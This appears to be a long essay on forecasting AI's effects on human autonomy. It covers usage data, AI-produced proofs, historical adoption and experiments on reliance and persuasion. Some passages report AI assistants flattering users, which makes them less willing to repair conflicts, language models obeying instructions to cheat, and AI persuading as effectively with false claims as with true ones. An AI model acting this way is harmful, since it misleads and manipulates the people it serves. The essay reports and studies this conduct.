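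The panels have also become more concerned about collective control. The 2016 panel thought attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided, partly because AI had no clear definition. The 2026 panel wrote that AI is changing billions of lives while the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy it, and asked readers to treat the direction of AI as a collective choice. Neither statement is a forecast that a later panel could check. All three reports have this weakness as evidence about autonomy, because the panels predicted what AI would do for people more concretely than how much people would decide.

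The third panel thinks that developers are running short of high-quality data and affordable computing power, and that the next advances will come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Later panels can check this. The 2021 panel's mistake about common sense is a reason to be cautious about any newly claimed limit. The third panel also said that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

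If Stanford keeps to its schedule, panels will answer the same questions ten more times by 2076. The 2016 panel attached no probabilities to its expectations, so readers can't tell whether it thought self-driving cars were 60% or 95% likely to become commonplace, and those two forecasts would score very differently. Each new panel could avoid this problem with little effort by adding a dozen precisely worded predictions for the next 5, 20 and 50 years, with a probability for each. By 2051, researchers would have a scored record of 20-year AI forecasts, which nobody has today.

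## What deployed AI systems solve now and how fast their use spreads

The AI100 panels predicted what AI would do for people. Researchers can now measure much of what it does, because AI companies record what users ask for and statisticians survey firms about whether they use AI. Forecasters can use these data as a baseline for capability and to estimate the speed of adoption, and by late 2026 capability and adoption look very different.

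### What people ask assistants to do

By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, economists at OpenAI and several universities, studied a sample of about 1.1 million conversations for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Software sorted the messages by topic, so nobody had to read them.

Nearly 80% of the ChatGPT conversations in the study were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. Tutoring and teaching made up about 10% of messages, programming 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text they supplied. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to 73% in a year, but the study covers only personal accounts, so it misses much of what people do with ChatGPT for their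 employers.

People can describe most of these problems in words and can judge or try out the answers themselves. They still have to act on the answers, for example by switching supplier after asking which electricity tariff is cheaper.

According to Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of January 2026, nearly half of conversations in the Claude app were for work, about a third were personal and about a fifth were for coursework. Among requests that businesses sent through their own software, Claude succeeded on around 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and roughly 45% of tasks that would take five hours or more. Claude judged its own success from the transcripts, so these rates may differ from what the businesses would have reported.

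Stanford University's annual AI Index shows that AI's abilities are uneven. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that AI agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3%. AI still did poorly at telling the time, planning in several steps and analysing finances. Robots succeeded in only 12% of household tasks such as folding clothes or washing dishes. The index came out in April, and some of these weaknesses may have shrunk since.

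Housework is hard to automate partly because physical mistakes, such as dropping a plate, are harder to undo than a bad recipe from a chatbot. Developers also have far more text to train on than recordings of people doing laundry. Households in 2026 can therefore get competent help from AI with a tax letter, but not with washing the dishes.

AI's clearest success in hospitals is also with text. Doctors in several hospital systems reported spending up to 83% less time on notes when software drafted them from conversations with patients. Evidence about diagnosis and treatment is much thinner. Lynch cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, nearly half of which relied on exam-style questions and only 5% of which used real clinical data.

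### Mathematics in 2026

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing papers that the keeper of a website about the problems had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Seven months later, an OpenAI model resolved a fairly well-known Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart.

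Checking an answer to an open problem takes much more work than scoring a benchmark. On FrontierMath, where Todd puts the best score at 94%, the organisers know the answers, and a program can check a model's answers against them. An open problem has no answer key, so somebody has to check the whole argument.

Much of that checking now happens in Lean, a proof assistant that dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) introduces it for general readers. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and every step of its proof as code. A small program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write the numbers as 2a and 2b and their sum as 2(a + b).

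The kernel doesn't check whether the definitions are the usual ones. If someone defined even numbers as multiples of four, the kernel would accept a similar proof, but of a different theorem. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out.

The main results of the autumn have reached different stages of verification.

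| Result | Date in 2026 | Checks so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | OpenAI's proof in Lean; mathematicians believe it is correct | A version people can learn from |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | Lean proofs for many; three withdrawals and 14 revisions | Full verification of about half the results |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis (among the 722) | 6 October | Human experts have worked through the proof | – |
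| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge with Claude) | 20 November | Several independent proof checkers | Human understanding of the proof |
| Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force (Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge) | 20 November | None outside the team | A numerical certificate that the proof needs |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium Prize question is whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the proof concerns a still fluid on which a smooth force acts. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI claims to have solved the two that amount to a disproof.

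OpenAI had its model attempt all six remaining Millennium problems, and it solved one. The attempt used up to 10,000 AI agents at once and took about 88 hours, and verification in Lean took another 17. Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems. Buckmaster said that OpenAI began only after learning of their work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before it was public, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. The result therefore doesn't clearly show what AI can do without human preparation.

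Mathematicians have so far learned little from the 166-page proof, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Buckmaster told NPR that a deeper understanding of the equations could improve models of turbulence and aircraft lift. Knowing only that the proof is valid does not improve those models.

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October came from about 4,000 problems it had given a model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of results, or roughly nine for every hundred problems. This ratio shows that readers saw a selection of the model's best work, but it isn't a success rate, because a family can cover several problems and OpenAI left out results it considered minor.

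Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI had published about 50% of the results without full verification. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports that he downloaded all the Lean proofs in the release and found them internally consistent, though he doesn't claim to understand them. His check can't cover the manuscripts without a Lean proof.

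One of the manuscripts proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the most famous open question about prime numbers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have since worked through the proof. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford recognised many ideas in it that people had considered but never combined.

Six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean code. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which would limit how far the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that Alpöge says he doesn't fully understand.

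The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the argument. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that the proof could be wrong only if all of these checkers had undetected bugs. The certificate covers only the original hypothesis, not the more general version that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

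Alpöge has not released the explanation in ordinary language. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length as 60,000 pages. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that "we just don't know what the proof is". The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

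The value of a proof that nobody understands depends on its use. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a certificate is enough to remove that assumption. Mathematicians who hoped for new ideas will have to extract them from the proof, which could take months or years, according to Hindustan Times. Mathematicians are also still checking a 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, the problem would probably have been solved at about the same time without AI.

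These results came much sooner than most forecasters expected, but they are weak evidence of how well AI assistants handle everyday tasks. *Understanding AI* suggests that models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Problems that a computer can't check

An AI system can make thousands of failed attempts at proving a theorem because each takes only computing time and the proof checker Lean rejects invalid proofs, but answers to medical questions can't be checked this way.

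Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used AI to look for a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose the protein to target and design a molecule, now called rentosertib, that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper et al., 2024) reports that going from the choice of protein to a drug candidate took about 18 months. The company then had to test the molecule on animals, healthy volunteers and finally patients.

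*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial designed to look for signs that the drug benefits patients. For 12 weeks, 71 patients took either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules. The volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but only 18 people took the highest dose, and the two groups' uncertainty ranges overlap. Larger and longer trials are needed to show whether the drug works.

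If a drug takes four years to design and eight to test, patients would still wait eight years even if AI cut the design stage to a week. AI could help more by choosing better candidates. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so better choices would produce more working drugs from the same number of trials, though each drug would still take years to test.

Other problems can't be solved without people's agreement or building work. Software might find the best route for a power line in minutes, but landowners have to accept it and crews have to put up the pylons. A family's assistant could compare every insurance policy on the market in a few seconds, but moving a grandmother into a care home would require her consent and an empty room, and nobody could be sure the choice was right until she had lived there for a while.

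A forecast that AI will solve major technical challenges needs to include a way to tell whether a solution works. When a computer can check the answer, progress can keep pace with AI development. Progress on fusion power, new medicines and better care for the elderly will also depend on how quickly people can run experiments, reach agreements and build things.

### Why factories waited decades for electricity

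Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. The economic historian Paul David reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not pass half until around 1920, almost forty years after Edison's first stations opened.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, with frames strong enough to hold the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use.

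When factories first adopted electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts that drove the machines. Warren Devine describes the next steps in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). Engineers gave each group of machines its own motor, and later did the same for each machine. Workers could then stop one machine without affecting the others. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, in single-storey buildings with lighter roofs, better daylight and room for overhead cranes.

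This slow reorganisation produced most of the gain. An owner with a working steam plant had little reason to tear it down, so new layouts spread mainly as firms built new factories. Architects, electricians and managers also had to learn to design and run them. Productivity in American manufacturing rose much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David links about half of the acceleration to the growth in electric motors.

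An insurance office that gives every clerk an AI assistant but keeps the same forms and approvals is like the factory that put an electric motor on its old shafts. Clerks write letters faster, but the letters wait just as long for a manager's signature. The comparison helps explain a delay but can't predict its length, because an office can change its procedures without pulling down the building.

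### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make productivity appear to fall at first, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a new general-purpose technology spend time and money on training, new procedures and better data. Statisticians count these costs but mostly don't count the results as an investment.

Suppose an insurer's 100 employees process 100,000 claims a year, or 1,000 each. In 2027, ten of them spend the year redesigning the work around AI. The other 90 process 90,000 claims, so measured productivity falls to 900 per employee, although the company now also has a better way of working. In 2030, all 100 employees work on claims again and process 130,000. Measured productivity is 30% above its starting level, and part of the increase is a return on the redesign, which nobody recorded as an investment.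 On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a J.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that including such hidden investment in computer hardware and software raises American productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure. The size of the correction depends on how much the hidden investment was worth, which they inferred from firms' stock-market values.

The J-curve theory can be used to excuse any disappointing figure, because productivity is flat both before a J-curve turns upward and when a technology isn't much use. To tell these apart, researchers have to check whether firms are reorganising and whether early adopters are now ahead. McElheran, Yang and colleagues did this for American manufacturers in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025). Firms that adopted AI became less productive at first, and some early adopters grew faster later. The data end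 in 2021, before firms could buy today's kind of AI assistant.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, getting people to try it, and changing organisations and laws to make good use of it. Very fast progress at the first stage may not speed up the last, which depends on how quickly people and institutions change.

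"AI as Normal Technology" predicts the longest delays in adoption where mistakes do serious harm. One of its examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker reported good results, but when researchers tested it on hospital patients, it missed two-thirds of the cases. Such failures give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly. Developers of driverless cars similarly have to show that a car is safe on a few streets before a city allows it on more, and laboratory tests can't replace that driving.

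Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that generative AI has spread unusually fast. Trying a chatbot requires no purchase, so they think the number of people who have used one is weak evidence of how fast the technology is spreading. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The main reply is that a capable AI system, unlike an electric motor, might help to redesign the workplace that adopts it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies would get a "drop-in remote worker". It would read the company's documents, join its chat channels and use the same software as everyone else, so the firm could take it on like a new employee. Earlier tools might then spread slowly because they take so much work to integrate, and a better one might overtake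 them within a few years.

Scott Alexander writes in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals such as doctors and lawyers have started to use chatbots without waiting for their institutions. This weakens the argument that institutional caution will slow the spread of AI, at least for work that a person can do alone at a computer.

The reply is convincing about training and paperwork but much less so about trust and liability. An AI assistant could fill in every form for a hospital's regulator, but it can't shorten a 12-week trial to two weeks or decide who pays when a patient is harmed. Even a brilliant new employee has to earn the authority to sign contracts. Capable AI might therefore remove most of the delay in an advertising agency but very little in an intensive care unit.

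### What the adoption data support

Individuals have taken up generative AI very quickly. Lynch reports that it reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, but puts the United States at only 28.3%, 24th among countries. The two figures almost certainly come from different measures, because the world could not average 53% if all but 23 countries were below 28.3%. The higher figure is close to a survey result in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, which reports that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025. The comparable figures three years after launch were 19.7% for the personal computer and 30.1% for the internet.

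The same survey supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people don't use generative AI much. Respondents used it in 5.7% of all working hours, up from 4.1% nine months earlier, so use was growing rapidly from a low level.

Firms have moved more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would take another four and a half to five years for half of American firms to use AI at all. The survey counts small and large firms equally, so the share of employees whose firms use AI is probably higher.

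Large companies are well ahead in adopting AI but have seen little financial benefit so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed flat at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this result, but the J-curve also predicts it for firms that are still reorganising. The measure is crude, since a company whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 5% would count the same in both years.

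AI's effects are hard to measure even for a single task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, reports a randomised trial with 16 programmers. They listed 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

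METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial appeared to be 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% faster, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considered the data unreliable because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the real gain was probably larger. METR's later work at Anthropic suggests that AI had substantially sped up the company's research by the autumn of 2026. The first trial is still a good reason to distrust what people say about their own productivity, but its results no longer show how current tools affect programmers' speed.

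The Danish data are also older than today's agents. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI might easily affect, including teachers, journalists and software developers, and matched their answers to official records. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Workers may have used the time they saved for other tasks, and AI created new work for some, such as teachers who now had to check homework for cheating.

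These figures are consistent with AI spreading slowly through organisations and quickly among individuals. They are much weaker evidence about Aschenbrenner's prediction, because the Danish data and the first METR trial predate assistants that could work for hours on their own. If he is right, firms that adopt agents in 2027 should reach routine use much faster than those that started in 2024. A statistical office could test this by asking firms when they bought a system and when they first relied on it.

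A forecaster who ignores the delay between capability and use will probably expect too much change in the next five years. The delay matters much less for forecasts of 2075. If AI spread only as fast as electric motors did, counting from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, most firms would have reorganised around it by the early 2060s. Wide adoption would not settle how much households let AI decide for them, because a family can own a capable assistant for years and still prefer to make its own decisions.

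## Experiments and usage studies on reliance and autonomy

People who prefer to make their own decisions today may lose that preference, or the ability to act on it, after years of using an AI assistant. Researchers study this by taking AI away from people who have used it, comparing different kinds of AI advice, and classifying real conversations with AI. Most of the experiments last between 15 minutes and a few months. They cover four parts of autonomy: people's ability to do things unaided, the quality of their judgement, what they delegate, and how easily others can influence them.

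### Doctors' skill after AI-assisted colonoscopy

Doctors use colonoscopies to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which such software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Doctors who get used to AI assistance may become worse at finding adenomas without it. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* describes a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI routinely at the end of 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which they found an adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% in the months before the change to 22.4% in the months after. But a before-and-after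 comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other possible causes, such as later patients being at lower risk.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among inexperienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, not significantly different from the start once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

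The Norwegian result is only weak evidence that using AI doesn't erode doctors' skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had not improved their detection, so they may have relied on it very little, in which case they would have had little reason to lose skill.

### Learning with an assistant

In the autumn of 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known classroom experiment, at a Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly 1,000 students. Some practised with textbooks and notes, some with a chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the hints version by 127%.

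The students then took an exam without AI. The table gives their results and those of other experiments that Fan (2026) reviews in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*.

| Participants | How they used AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish high-school students | Chatbot that gave answers | 17% lower exam scores |
| Turkish high-school students | Chatbot that gave hints | No detectable difference |
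| Software engineers learning a new code library | AI help while programming | 17% lower quiz scores |
| 120 undergraduates | Unrestricted chatbot for study | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| 211 learners | AI assistant for study | 0.27 standard deviations higher, mostly lasting a week |
| 968 people practising empathic conversation | AI that assessed and coached their attempts | Improvement of 0.98 standard deviations |

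A gain of 0.27 standard deviations would move an average learner from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. In that experiment, people who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they worked without it. In the empathy experiment, the participants did the talking and the AI gave feedback. AI can therefore improve unaided skill, at least when learners still do the work themselves. Fan considers this explanation strong but unproven, because experimenters have randomly assigned the tools people use but not how much thinking they do while using them.

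A single session with AI can reduce people's unaided performance. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave American adults fraction problems and let about half of them ask GPT-5 for the answers. The AI group lost access without warning after 11 problems and got 71% of the last three right, compared with 77% in the control group. An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but it probably removed more weak participants from the control group than from the AI group.

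Comparisons between types of users are much harder to interpret. Of the people with access to GPT-5, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later got 65% right. Those who had asked for hints got 76%, and the few who reported not using the AI got 89%. The control group had almost the same experience as these non-users but got 77%, so the non-users were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start, although a pretest with three easy problems hadn't shown it. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who chose AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who chose to do without it.

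Liu and colleagues didn't pay participants for correct answers, so some may have stopped trying after losing a convenient tool. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that results like these don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

Evidence from ordinary schoolwork covers a longer period but has weaker controls. A study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform found that, after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems a chatbot can solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered and rose on unsupervised ones, as one would expect if many students were getting answers from AI. FutureEd notes that the study, released in June 2026, has not yet been peer reviewed.

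### Judgement with an assistant that agrees

People can also misjudge how much they have learned. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a board game with AI help and 100 played without. The helped players did better while they had the AI but showed no reliable advantage afterwards. They still rated their unaided play more highly than the other group rated theirs. People who overestimate their skill in this way have less reason to practise or check their work.

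Sycophancy, an AI assistant's tendency to flatter its user, can also distort the user's view of other people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 preprint later published in *Science* in 2026, reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. Participants either read AI advice about an imagined conflict or discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received advice that took their side were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict than those who received advice that didn't. They also trusted the AI more and were more likely to want to use it again.

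The agreeable AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the effect. A woman who asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her brother might not hear how the argument looked to him. The experiments measured intentions just after the advice, so they don't show whether people went on to repair fewer relationships.

Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. Participants corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. Training may not be enough to prevent this, since Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors who had studied how AI works still followed wrong advice.

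People can also trust AI too little. In another trial in the same review, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access kept control of the diagnosis but were less accurate than GPT-4 alone. A good measure of judgement has to count the good advice people reject as well as the bad advice they accept.

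### How often people hand over judgements

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published study of how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three risks: users coming to believe something false, leaving moral judgements to the AI, and leaving it actions that should express their own values. Having Claude write every message to a partner could count as the third risk, but letting it pick an electricity tariff would not.

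A small Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated each risk in the remaining conversations as absent, mild, moderate or severe. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe forms of the other two risks were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

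These rates mostly measure risk rather than harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had acted on false beliefs, and in 0.018% that they had taken actions out of line with their own values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

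The ratings are also less precise than the reported agreement suggests. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The analysis also treats each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who asks one reasonable question about their marriage every evening for a year and gradually stops deciding anything themselves.

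In conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe risks to autonomy became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause may be a change in who sends ratings. Users also gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains its assistant to win approval could therefore unintentionally make it worse for people's autonomy.

Emotional dependence also seems to affect a small share of users but a large number of people. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which is about a million of its 700 million weekly users. Some studies of companion chatbots link heavy use to loneliness, while others find that the chatbots reduce it. Lonely people may use them more, which would produce the link even if the chatbots did no harm.

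### Setting a goal and leaving the rest to AI

Delegation can change what people are willing to do. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so people could earn more by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they let a machine report and gave it only a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, honesty fell to as low as 12%. According to the preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, requests for cheating rose whether people chose to delegate or were required to.

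A person who gives an assistant a general goal can benefit from a lie without asking for one. Someone who would never invent a business expense might still tell an assistant to make her tax bill as low as possible. If she would be ashamed of the result, delegating has separated her actions from her values, but if she wanted to cheat all along, it has only made cheating more comfortable. The experiment's data can't be used to distinguish these cases, because it recorded participants' instructions but not whether they regretted the results.

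When people gave written instructions to cheat fully, language models were far more likely to obey than human agents. Explicit prohibitions for the particular task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. A family that replaces its accountant with an AI assistant might therefore lose someone who would have refused. But the stakes were small and nobody faced an audit, so the rates wouldn't carry over directly to real tax returns.

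People already routinely hand whole tasks to AI. Fan reports that in 32.6% of conversations in Anthropic's usage data, the user gives an instruction and takes the result, making this the most common type of conversation. In a separate set of 574,740 student conversations, about 47% were similarly direct. These figures don't show whether people checked the results or could have done the work themselves.

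### Persuasion by AI

In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released the largest test so far of AI against skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

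AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

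Speed and volume seem to explain most of AI's advantage over human debaters. AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

People should sometimes change their minds after hearing many facts, so doing so is not in itself a loss of autonomy. But false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. The amount of information may therefore have made them feel better able to judge the case for themselves than they were.

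In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the shift among people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 for AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for humans. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A single conversation could still matter if it took place the night before an election. The participants were paid to stay and listen, and the AI's only task was to persuade them, so an ordinary assistant that answers a question about pensions may have far less influence.

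### Where AI may increase autonomy

Testing people without AI doesn't measure what they gain while using it. For example, a blind woman whose phone reads her post aloud no longer has to show her bank statements to a neighbour.

Experiments in mental health care provide some evidence that chatbots can increase autonomy. Bengio and colleagues report that chatbots built for therapy can produce small to moderate improvements in depression, partly because they are available at any hour. Depression can stop people from acting on their own plans, so relieving it can increase their autonomy, especially if they can't get or afford a therapist. General chatbots are less dependable, and some evidence suggests that they can reinforce delusions in vulnerable users.

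In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues describe a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser questions over WhatsApp, and the rest received a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to business results. It helped owners whose businesses were already doing well but hurt those who were struggling, apparently because they had asked for help with harder problems. Access to advice gives people more control only if the advice suits their situation or they can tell when it doesn't.

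### What weeks can show about decades

None of the experiments covered here lasted long enough to tell whether skill loss from AI use is more likely to level off or to continue. If people who use AI lost 6% of a skill in the first year, the loss might stop there, or they might keep losing 6% of what remained each year and have only about 16% of the original skill after thirty years. People may also recover a skill quickly when they need it again.

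Societies also adapt. Schools can move exams back into supervised rooms, and hospitals can make doctors work without AI one day a week. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an employer checks whether staff notice when AI is wrong. But adaptation has limits. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave elite debaters eight hours of coaching against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters used more facts but did not become clearly more persuasive.

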